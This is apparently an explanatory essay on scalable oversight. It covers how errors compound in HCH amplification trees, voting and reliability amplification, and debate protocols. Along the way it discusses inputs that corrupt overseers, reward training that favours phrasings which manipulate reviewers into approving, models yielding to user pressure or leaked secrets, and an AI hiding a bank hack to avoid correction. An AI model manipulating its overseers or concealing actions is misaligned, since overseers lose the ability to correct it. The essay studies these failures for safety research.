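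Let d be the chance that one bad sub-answer makes the answer above it bad. The 67% figure assumes that d is 1. For smaller values, let r be the chance that a sub-answer is bad. An H with ten sub-answers can go wrong by failing personally, with chance ε, or because a bad sub-answer misleads them, with chance of about 10 × d × r. While these chances are small, they roughly add up:

chance of a bad answer ≈ ε + 10d × r.

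Each step up the tree therefore multiplies the failures from below by about 10d and adds ε for the new H. At the bottom, where people answer alone, r is just ε. Two values of d give very different results:

| Level | Calls | Bad answers if d = 0.05 | Bad answers if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| One level up | 100 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Two levels up | 10 | 0.18% | 0.70% |
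| Top | 1 | 0.19% | 1.5% |

The two cases fall on either side of d = 0.1, where 10d equals one. Below that value, failures from far down the tree fade before they reach the top, so extra levels do little harm. With d = 0.05, the failure rate at the top never rises above about 0.2%, however deep the tree. With d = 0.2, the failure rate roughly doubles at each level until it is too high to keep doubling. A tree with ten levels below the top, which needs about 11 billion calls, would then fail about 66% of the time.

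How carefully people check the replies they receive can therefore matter more than how often they fail. Halving ε roughly halves the failure rate at the top, while cutting d from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces it about eightfold. But none of the experiments described so far measured d, and some safety measures would raise it. Christiano proposed letting H see only a few words, to protect against corrupting inputs, but this leaves H little to check a reply against. H may also skip the instruction to check replies.

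### Three answers instead of one

The usual remedy for random failures is to do the work several times and take a majority vote. If three people answer the same question independently, the majority is bad only if at least two of them fail. Exactly two fail with chance 3ε²(1 − ε), and all three with chance ε³. The sum is

3ε² − 2ε³.

If ε is 0.1%, this probability is about 3 in a million. If any bad sub-answer still spoils the final answer, a tree with a vote on each of its 1,111 questions fails about 0.33% of the time, compared with 67% without voting. This calculation assumes that two people who fail give the same bad answer, as they must if the only choices are design A and design B.

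The votes have to come early. Suppose the project instead runs the whole tree three times and votes only on the final answers. Each run has a 67% chance of being bad, so by the formula the vote has about a 75% chance of being bad, which is worse than a single run. A majority vote improves on a single answer only if that answer is more likely to be good than bad.

Voting on every question also takes more calls than it first appears. Reaching the 0.33% figure takes only 3,333 calls if the three people who answer a question all work from the same ten sub-answers, which is possible if the overseer's manual sets the subquestions. If people choose their own, each of the three needs a separate set of replies, and so does everyone below them. The number of calls then triples again at every level, for a total of 83,793.

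### When the people who count the votes also fail

Software can count votes if the answers are identical. But one person may write "A costs a fifth less" and another "B costs 25% more", and somebody has to recognize that these answers agree. If a person does this and fails with probability ε, each question goes wrong at least about 0.1% of the time, however good the three answers were. The tree in which people share sub-answers is then back at 67%.

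In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) studied a similar problem in machines. He considered circuits made of gates, small components that each compute one output from a few inputs. He assumed that every gate, including the majority gates meant to correct the others, sometimes gives the wrong output. Evans and Schulman (2003) explain in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* that his method alternated levels of computation with levels of correction, in which majority gates combined three separate copies of each result.

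In the example tree, this means giving each of the three people their own set of replies and having a fallible person count every vote. A botched count then spoils only one of the three answers at the next level, where the other two can outvote it. The tree now fails only about 0.19% of the time, even if every bad sub-answer misleads the person who reads it:

| Arrangement (ε = 0.1%, d = 1) | Calls | Chance that the tree fails |
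|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1,111 | 67% |
| Three whole trees, one vote at the end | 3,333 | 75% |
| Vote on every question, shared sub-answers, software counts | 3,333 | 0.33% |
| The same, but a person counts | 4,444 | 67% |
| Vote on every question, separate sub-answers, a person counts | 111,724 | 0.19% |

This protection fails in deeper trees. With ten levels below the top, the failure rate of the last arrangement is about 1.5%, and with thirteen it is close to 100%. An H who relies on ten sub-answers multiplies their error rate by about ten before the next vote, and eventually the vote cannot bring it back down. A small improvement in the reliability of individuals can prevent this. If ε were 0.07% instead of 0.1%, the failure rate would level off near 0.11%, however deep the tree.

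Von Neumann found a similar threshold for his circuits. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives the calculation for one majority gate. If each of three inputs is wrong with chance r, and the gate itself fails with chance ε, its output is wrong with chance

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3r² − 2r³).

The gate helps only if this is less than r. For r below one half, that requires r(1 − r) to be greater than ε/(1 − 2ε). Since r(1 − r) is at most one quarter, a gate with ε of 1/6 or more always raises the error rate. Below 1/6, the gate helps only over a certain range of r. For example, if ε is 10%, the gate lowers the error rate when its inputs are wrong between about 15% and 50% of the time, and raises it when they are wrong less often.

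Von Neumann could show that reliable computation was possible only for ε below 0.73%. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that for tree-shaped circuits of three-input gates the true limit is 1/6, and Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The limit is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. This is about 17% for three inputs, 23% for five and 27% for seven. Above the limit, no arrangement of such gates in a tree can reliably compute functions of many inputs, however much redundancy it has. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that the limit for two inputs is about 8.9%.

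These theorems describe gates that output yes or no and fail independently, so they apply only loosely to people. But between 19% and 31% of survey respondents in Nakamura and Imai's data failed each attention check, which is above the three-input limit. If all those failures were random, three-way majority votes counted by similar people could not make a tree reliable.

Perfect counting would remove this limit. Sun shows that a majority vote over enough answers can then correct any random error rate below one half. For example, if people fail 19% of the time, it would take 21 answers per question to bring the failure rate below 0.1%.

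Random failures are also easier to outvote when a question has many possible answers. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) studies gates with q possible outputs, where every wrong output is equally likely. The right value then needs only more votes than any single wrong value, not a majority. With very many inputs per gate, reliable computation is possible for any error probability ε below (q − 1)/q, which is 75% for four possible outputs. People's errors are unlikely to spread so evenly. For example, several people suspected of using chatbots gave the same answer, that they wanted to have dinner with Alan Turing.

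### Reliability amplification

Most questions in HCH have no short list of possible answers. Christiano addressed this harder case in 2016 under the name reliability amplification, which aims to build a more reliable agent out of several copies of one that usually behaves well. He assumed that an agent fails with probability ε and, as a worst case, treated a failing agent as an adversary trying to cause harm.

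In his scheme, three agents discuss a question, and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, each approving as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three agents are good, the result is good. The scheme probably fails if two are adversaries, but the chance of having two is only about 3ε².

The scheme's value depends on the case with one adversary, which happens with probability about 3ε. Picking one of the three proposals at random would choose the adversary's a third of the time, so the failure rate would be ε, the same as with one agent. The two good agents therefore have to recognise each other, or recognise a good proposal, more often than chance. If they let the bad proposal through only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. Repeating the procedure could then lower it much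 further.

Ordinary majority voting relies on good answers matching, so it can fail when a question has many good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies of this agent will usually give three different answers. Unless the copies with good answers can agree on one, voting can't distinguish the bad answer from the rest or reduce the failure rate below 1%, however many copies vote.

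One way around this is to vote on whether a single answer is acceptable. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had one language model propose an answer and several others check it, each voting to approve or reject. If too few approved, the first model tried again. Good answers don't have to match, but the checkers must approve some good answer more often than any bad one.

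Watts and Sokol tested this with six checkers and required four to approve each answer. In one task, a user pressed the model to agree with a wrong answer to a maths problem, and it did so 62% of the time. With checkers, 15.6% of the approved answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In the other task, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. Adding checkers reduced its failure rate from 22% to 3.2%.

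These results show that checkers with ordinary judgment can help. In the maths task, they approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones. But the tests used two prompts chosen because the models often failed on them. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that the condition on approvals will hold when the number of possible answers is enormous. The condition is also harder to meet if the proposer is an adversary looking for the bad answer that checkers are most likely to approve.

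Christiano saw three further difficulties. Some tasks require a series of decisions that only make sense together. For example, three agents may each propose a good first step for a transit plan but have different plans in mind. Choosing one agent's first step commits the group to that agent's plan, and if that agent later fails, the others don't know how to continue. The agents would need to build a shared version of the plan, including any private notes and intentions it depends on, so that any of them could continue it.

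The agents also need similar abilities. Two well-meaning people in a discussion with a malicious superintelligence will probably lose control of the outcome, even if they can outvote it. The superintelligence can push them towards whichever of their own proposals is more likely to go wrong in ways too subtle for them to foresee, so it doesn't need them to accept a proposal of its own. People in HCH are roughly equal in ability, and so are copies of one model.

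Agents who spend time arguing and criticising have less time to think about the question, so making their answers more reliable may lower their quality. Christiano thought it unclear whether one could make up this loss.

### Whether reliability can keep up

The tree makes answers better by combining many calls, but also multiplies failures. Reliability amplification reduces failures, but at some cost in quality. Iterated amplification needs both to improve over repeated rounds, and Christiano gave a condition for this:

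Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

A round of ordinary amplification increases capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. A round of reliability amplification reduces capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R.

Suppose a project does m rounds of ordinary amplification and n rounds of reliability amplification. Capability rises overall if mΔ′ > nΔ. The failure rate falls overall if R^n > R′^m, or equivalently if n log R > m log R′. Some choice of m and n satisfies both requirements exactly when Christiano's inequality holds.

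In the example tree, if every bad sub-answer does damage, adding a level multiplies failures by roughly ten, so R′ is 10. A majority vote of three cuts a 0.1% failure rate to 3 in a million, so R is about 333. One such vote then offsets the failures added by about two and a half new levels. The condition holds if those levels add more capability than the vote removes. But if agents are poor at recognising good proposals and R is only 1.5, each new level needs almost six rounds of reliability amplification, and every round uses thinking time.

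If the scheme works like a majority vote, the prospects improve as failures become rarer. The failure rate falls roughly to its square, so R grows as ε shrinks, while R′ stays about the same. A process that starts out reliable enough can then always stay ahead. If agents can only cut failures by a constant factor, R doesn't grow and the outcome depends on the specific values. There is no agreed unit for measuring Δ and Δ′, so the inequality gives the required condition but doesn't show whether it is met. Christiano considered it quite plausible but not certain that it is. He also noted that the unreliability of people and of the learning process limits how low ε can go.

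Christiano considered reliability amplification necessary if the model learns by imitation. He thought training by reward already had some protection, because a rare mistake by the overseer changes the average reward only slightly. He wrote that without a good solution to the problem, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent from weaker ones.

A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that it assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If agents are likely to fail on a particular question, voting makes failure more likely. For example, when each of three people has a 60% chance of failing in the same way, a majority fails about 65% of the time.

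The commenter then realised that Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. But the commenter didn't see why any chance of failure should remain if designers restrict the inputs so that no question can corrupt the agent. For people, at least, some chance remains because a tired H can skip a step on a harmless question when a different H, or the same one on another day, would not. Reliability amplification suits lapses of this kind.

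### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) have since used language models to test voting on every step at a large scale, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

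Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on a move. The model received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. On typical steps, models like this one made roughly one error per thousand calls. At that rate, a million-step run without voting would almost certainly contain an error.

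In place of a fixed majority, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a model errs with chance ε, and all its errors agree, the wrong answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with chance

ε^k / (ε^k + (1 − ε)^k).

With ε at 0.1%, requiring a lead of three cuts the chance of error to about one in a billion per step, and the whole run has about a 99.9% chance of success. With a lead of two, that chance would be only about 35%. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. In the example tree, if software does the counting and sub-answers are shared, a lead of two would reduce the failure rate to about 0.11%. Most questions would need only two calls, because the first two answers would usually agree.

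The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Long answers were often a sign that the model had become confused, and about one in ten of them was wrong. More importantly, such answers tended to be wrong on the same steps, so discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. A similar rule for people might discard answers given implausibly quickly, but only if such answers are more likely to be wrong.

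The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Almost every step took only a few votes to settle, but one took 18. In the incorrect answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for that step, the model confused the bottom disk of a stack with the top one. These answers contain the same illegal move but different resulting positions. Since the vote was on the move and the position together, this split the wrong votes between two candidates. The correct answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

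This is strong evidence that voting on every step can keep random errors from accumulating over a very long process. It also supports the calculation that voting on whole trees comes too late. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

But the puzzle suited voting unusually well. Each step had one correct answer, and software could compare answers character by character. The model was also given the strategy, so it didn't have to decide how to divide the problem, which an H must often do. Cognizant, the company behind the research, likewise describes it in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as the execution of a known plan.

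A smaller experiment in the same paper came closer to HCH. Models multiplied large numbers by repeatedly splitting the problem in two, and other models voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. This suggests that voting can work for decomposition too, at least in arithmetic, where a good split is easy to recognise.

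The errors in the Hanoi puzzle were also mostly of the kind that voting can correct. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on a version of the puzzle falls with length as it would if small random errors accumulated. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured errors step by step and found that OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step of puzzles with up to 12 disks.

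Pushkin and Abbé then tried the same kind of voting on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most steps were at least as easy as before, but in larger versions o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Its most common mistake on the hardest was to leave one piece out of a long row when writing down the new position. Enough calls made this mistake that it won the vote, and collecting more votes didn't help.

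## Why voting does not remove failures that people share

When a question leads most people in HCH to depart from their instructions, they can fail in the same way, as o4-mini's calls did in Checkers Jumping. Adding voters then makes the bad answer look better supported without correcting it.

### The same average, concentrated on a few questions

Suppose the failure rate ε is still 0.1%, but everyone follows instructions on the same 999 questions in a thousand and disobeys on the other one. Whether three people or three hundred answer that question, they all fail, so the failure rate after a vote is still 0.1%. In the tree of 1,111 calls, voting on every question cut the chance of a bad final answer from 67% to 0.33% when failures were random. With shared failures, it stays at 67%, assuming that one bad sub-answer spoils the result and that each question in the tree independently has a one-in-a-thousand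 chance of being bad.

Voting raises the failure rate when most people, but not all, disobey. If 60% of people disobey in the same way, the failure rate rises from about 65% with three voters to 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. If fewer than half disobey, voting lowers the failure rate, but only slowly when the share is close to half. If 45% of people disobey, a majority vote fails 37% of the time with eleven voters and still fails about 16% of the time with 101.

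A low average failure rate can hide these questions. Suppose that 60% of people disobey on one question in 600, and that everyone follows instructions on the rest. Then ε is again 0.1%, but adding voters raises the failure rate towards one in 600, or 0.17%. With enough voters, the failure rate approaches the share of questions on which p(x), the chance that a randomly chosen person disobeys the instruction, is above one half. Designers who plan to rely on voting need to estimate that share separately from ε, because an ε of 0.1% is compatible with any share from zero to almost 0.2%.

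### Failures that are partly shared

Real failures are probably a mixture of random and shared ones. One way to describe the mixture is to pick a question and two people at random and ask how often both fail. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance is

ε² + ρε(1 − ε).

With ε at 0.1%, this probability is one in a million if ρ is zero and about one in 10,000 if ρ is 0.1. Nakamura and Imai found larger correlations between attention checks, but those were between one person's failures on different checks. A project can deal with such correlations by taking each vote on a question from a different person, although that doesn't help when the question itself causes the failure.

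Suppose that some failures come from questions on which everybody disobeys and the rest are random, with ε still at 0.1%. The figures below are for a tree in which software counts the votes and the voters share their sub-answers.

| Share of failures that everybody has in common | Tree fails with three voters per question | Tree fails with unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
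| 10% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| All | 67% | 67% |

Once a tenth of the failures are shared, adding voters beyond the first three has almost no benefit. Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, the tree with three voters fails about four times as often as it would if all failures were random.

Software engineers encountered this problem when they tried to make programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority output. The method depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 independently written versions of a program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a function to describe how prone programmers are to faults that make their versions fail together, much as p(x) does for people in the tree. From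 it they derived a condition under which several versions are more reliable than one.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that the assumption of independence does not hold. Several versions should still fail less often than one, but experts disagree about how much less, and the dependence in any particular system is hard to measure. HCH has the same difficulty. People who never meet can't copy each other, but they may still find the same questions confusing or the same instructions objectionable.

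### Overseers who start from the same answer

In amplification, people also consult the same model and can adopt its errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check a model they know is usually right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last estimate. Half of the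 participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

The research did not make participants better judges than someone who just copied GPT-4. Final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research failed to help partly because GPT-4's suggestions for it were often poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

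Errors of this kind depend more on the question than on the person. In the analysis by Recchia and colleagues, participants' confidence in the correct answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people (a standard deviation of 0.85 against 0.29, in log-odds). Some of that variation is ordinary difficulty, which would also make people fail on the same questions.

This limits how accurate a vote among such overseers could be. If eleven people are each right 74% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 96% of the time. But if they all defer to GPT-4, the majority is right only when GPT-4 is, which is 75% of the time, no matter how many people vote. The participants did not defer completely, so a vote among them might do somewhat better than 75%, but anyone who assumed independence would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

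An earlier experiment with 192 people and a weaker model had a similar result. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it freely were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. In its test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, while those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises the score but provides no oversight on the questions people can't answer themselves, where they need it most.

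The participants were laypeople answering specialist questions with very simple forms of help, so the results are weak evidence about full debate or expert overseers. Their errors were also not necessarily disobedience, since they could follow their instructions exactly and still trust the model too much. But voting cannot distinguish a shared error of judgment from a shared departure from instructions, and it does not remove either one.

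Shared errors also matter when H combines answers to different questions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that researches whether the next generation of AI is safe. The agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The ten papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

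Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources: AI agents share training data and internal parameters, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Dependence can also exist among a group of results even when no two are correlated, so comparing results in pairs can miss it. In their view, debate, amplification and related methods had no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

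An H in the tree faces a small version of this problem. Three copies may each report that trams are cheaper than buses, and H will naturally treat this as three pieces of evidence, but if all three relied on the same consultant's estimate, there is only one. H cannot discover this from the answers alone, so people who follow the manual perfectly can still return an overconfident answer.

### How a search finds the bad questions

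The calculations above assume that bad questions are as common in the tree as they are elsewhere. Searching for persuasive or profitable questions can make bad ones much more common. Suppose a company that wants to build the trams drafts 1,000 versions of a question about costs and submits whichever gets the reply it likes best. If each draft independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making everyone disobey, the chance that at least one draft does so is 63%. With 5,000 drafts, it is over 99%.

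A model trained by reward will tend to produce whatever raises its score. If some phrasings make people stop following their instructions and approve, training favours those phrasings, even if nobody intends it to. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

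Voting does make such a search harder. A wording that makes 20% of people disobey will make a majority of an eleven-person panel disobey only about 1% of the time. But a wording that works on 60% of people succeeds more often against the panel than against one person. Voting therefore protects the tree only if the search cannot find a wording that works on most people.

### Showing each person less

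Christiano explained in *Universality and security amplification* why voting fails against attacks, the corrupting inputs described earlier. If a clever argument persuades him to sabotage the group's work, it will also persuade ten copies of him, so the copies can't outvote the sabotage. He uses "security amplification" for the problem of combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

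His solution is to split questions until no one has to read anything complicated enough to contain an attack. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity, and people can keep splitting questions until they reach some basic level k₀. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can break a dangerous question into pieces too simple to be attacks. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Building groups out of groups might raise the required complexity until no feasible attack remains.

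Christiano tentatively measures complexity by how unlikely a question is to arise without anyone trying to cause harm. If μ(Q) is the chance that a person choosing questions by some innocent method would pick Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, using logarithms to base 2. One that comes up once in 10⁸ draws has about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10³⁰ has about 100. Christiano guesses that 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ would not, which puts the limit somewhere between 27 and 100 bits.

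A subquestion is simpler than its parent if it could have come from many different parents. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If each H asks 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question, by Christiano's calculation. He expected to find a better definition of complexity. He later concluded that meta-execution, his procedure for splitting both questions and reasoning, could not solve the problem alone.

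The scheme is designed for failures that only an elaborate input triggers. It gives no direct protection when most people disobey on a short, ordinary question, because that question is already at the basic level. Such questions should be easy to find. Christiano thought a team could test 100 million random questions for attacks, which would include about 100,000 bad ones if one in a thousand were bad. But the testers will miss any departure from instructions that also seems reasonable to them.

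Small inputs can also create shared failures. Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people hold much of their knowledge in a form they can use only on a whole task. A translator who reads a full sentence draws on years of practice that they could not write down as rules. If each person sees only one word, the group loses that ability. Christiano had accepted this loss for translation, where the group might have to rely on a dictionary. Wei Dai thought the loss was more serious for understanding requests and keeping the user in control, because the group needs those abilities to split questions safely.

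Misreading an ambiguous sentence is one failure that people share. People with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence has two meanings, so an H who sees only a fragment will tend to take it too literally. "What will line 4 cost?" might mean the cost of building the line or of running it, and a person who has read the whole discussion knows which. If the question is about running costs, people who see only those five words may still nearly all choose building costs, and a vote would then select the wrong meaning.

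The group could learn the missing skills from outside, for example from books or by questioning other people. Wei Dai saw the same dilemma there, because large pieces of outside material might corrupt whoever reads them, and small pieces leave out information the group needs. He also asked why one wouldn't program a computer instead, if people respond to small fragments only as they were trained to. Christiano replied that people could still do more with small inputs than a hand-written program could. He added that, more importantly, amplification might make a method practical even if it is far too slow to use directly.

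Christiano called the criticism reasonable but not decisive. He distinguished an AI that misunderstands what its user wants from one that tries to avoid correction. If an AI asked to make money hacks a bank without realising that the user would object, he would call that a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to stop the user from objecting. Wei Dai agreed that the original criticism had used "corrigible" in a broader sense than Christiano did. This settles the minimum that small inputs must guarantee, but it does not show that a group with so little context would be competent enough to use.

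Their exchange also shows that Wei Dai and another close reader misunderstood the instruction, mentioned earlier, not to ask for the user's values first and then for the best action. Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of other readers had misunderstood it too. Christiano explained that H should instead ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to learn more about the user and to reject a step that would stop the user from intervening. He added that readers had probably misunderstood this explanation as well. If Wei Dai's guess is anywhere near right, p(x) for this instruction is well above one half among people who were trying hard to understand it.

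### A limit on how much people get wrong

Geoffrey Irving, an author of the original debate proposal, has suggested a way to live with shared errors without knowing where they are. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, begins by treating the human as a function

H: X → ΔY.

X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. Given a question, H returns one answer drawn from a distribution, since people don't always answer the same question in the same way.

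A machine M is a procedure that consults H many times, such as an HCH tree. M is too expensive to run in full, so two AI debaters argue about its result and a person checks only a small part. The usual safety argument assumes that M(H), the answer from a full run, would be safe. Irving considers this a demanding assumption, because M must then overcome every human error by itself. It has to repeat questions to overcome random errors and find different questions to avoid systematic ones.

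A more realistic starting point is a weaker machine N, which gives safe answers if H makes no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Irving then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. This ε differs slightly from the failure rate used so far, because it counts questions that H gets wrong for any reason instead of calls on which H disobeys. The aim is to change the debate, or to build a robust M out of N, so that the result is safe whenever the assumption holds.

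In the changed debate, one debater defends a claim and the other, the critic, attacks it. The critic may reject some questions, up to a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate consults H on a rejected question, the critic can replace the answer with any other. For example, suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so the critic can reject one. If the case for transit design B rests entirely on the cost of one tunnel, the critic can win by rejecting the question about the tunnel. If the case has three separate supports and needs only two, it survives the loss of one.

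If both debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can win exactly when some argument for the claim would survive errors on any ε-fraction of questions. The critic can choose the most damaging errors, so the errors people really make cannot overturn a winning argument as long as they affect no more than an ε-fraction of questions. A rejection covers a question no matter who answers it, so the defender gains nothing by asking more people the same question and has to draw on different questions instead.

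The critic's list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes to represent it with a copy of the critic. Before the debate, the designers save a snapshot of the critic's internal state and test it on questions drawn from μ to check that it rejects at most a fraction ε of them. To check whether a question is on the list, they ask the snapshot, then reset it to erase any record of the query. During the debate, the critic can change H's answer only where the snapshot rejects the question. This applies Barnes's cross-examination rule to the list, so that the critic can't change it later to suit the argument.

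The snapshot requires working out in advance which questions will matter, and that could be very hard. Building the list of questions gradually might help, but Irving does not know how to do so when different branches of an argument involve overlapping questions. It is also unclear how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited ability, as real ones do.

The choice of μ causes a deeper problem. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions they receive once the debaters have learned to play well. People might be wrong on only 0.1% of everyday questions, while trained debaters choose strange questions that fall mostly within that 0.1%. A low error rate on everyday questions would then not be evidence of safety. Designers can observe the induced distribution by watching the debaters,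 but they still have to assume that people are rarely wrong on it, and it can shift whenever the debaters receive more training.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the most important questions have no known correct answers to compare people's answers with. Irving suggested that a larger and more expert team with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some evidence about the error rate of ordinary overseers. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

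The first suggestion should expose errors caused by haste or ignorance. It will miss errors that the better team also makes, such as rejecting an instruction for a reason that thoughtful people share. The second gives as much protection as the task allows, but is unrelated to how often people are wrong.

Wei Dai's other objection was that a tiny fraction of all questions may include every question that matters. Dai's example was a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, with a perfectly informed oracle in place of the human and μ spread evenly over all programs. The critic could reject every question that bears on that program, since these are a negligible share of the total. Unless the defender could settle the matter without the oracle, the critic would win even when the claim was true. Similarly, perhaps a thousand out of a billion possible questions concern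 this city's trams, so an ε of one in a million would let the critic rewrite all of them. Irving's reply did not address Dai's example. A μ covering only questions about the trams would prevent the problem, but designers would then have to know that people are rarely wrong about trams in particular.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too simple to describe people. They make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and many of those mistakes are close to random. But manipulation produces errors in a direction someone else has chosen. Letting the critic pick the worst errors covers manipulation in principle, but only if the manipulated answers stay within ε.

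### Protocols from 2026

Two later protocols also require arguments that do not depend on a few answers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The second debater can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and wins if the objection is correct. Otherwise, they pick a sub-claim and the debate continues on that. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

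Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the claim is false, a debater who says that 66 papers support it must be lying about at least 17 of them, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes a lie about a quarter of the time. If the debater says that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could be enough, and finding it might mean checking all 50. The protocol accepts the first kind of argument and rejects the second. If each round has a one-in-four chance of following a lie, an attempt of five rounds has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim. About 3,000 attempts would then catch it 95% of the time, whereas the full tree has 9.5 billion judgments at the bottom.

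This guards against lies by the debaters, but Li and colleagues treat the person's final judgment as correct by definition. A debater who truthfully says that a paper is sound loses if people would wrongly judge it unsound. The protocol gives some incidental protection against such errors, because people would have to misjudge 17 papers to reverse the conclusion in the example. Scattered mistakes are unlikely to do that, but a shared prejudice, such as too much trust in a popular statistical method, easily could.

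*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one AI system instead of two debaters. The system carries out a long computation that consults people, then proves to a checker that the result is right. The method works for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change. The system would have to falsify more than that fraction of the answers to mislead the checker, so checking a random sample is enough. If the fraction is 1%, 300 random checks would find a false answer about 95% of the time.

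The fraction here refers to the answers that the computation uses. Defining it this way avoids Wei Dai's worry about a critic rejecting every relevant question, but it also requires people to be reliable on those particular questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote removes an error only if most people don't make it. Rephrasing can remove a shared misreading if people don't misread the new wording in the same way, but it will do little when most people understand the question and object to the task.

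## People who set the task aside on purpose

*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, by the AI safety researcher Joe Collman, argues that debate between capable enough debaters would usually lead to deliberate override, in which people understand an instruction but judge something else more important. Collman starts with debate because the argument is clearest there, but he sees the same tension in any system trained on human approval. People approve of a good solution to the task they set, but also of many other things the system could do for them.

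### The question-ignoring argument

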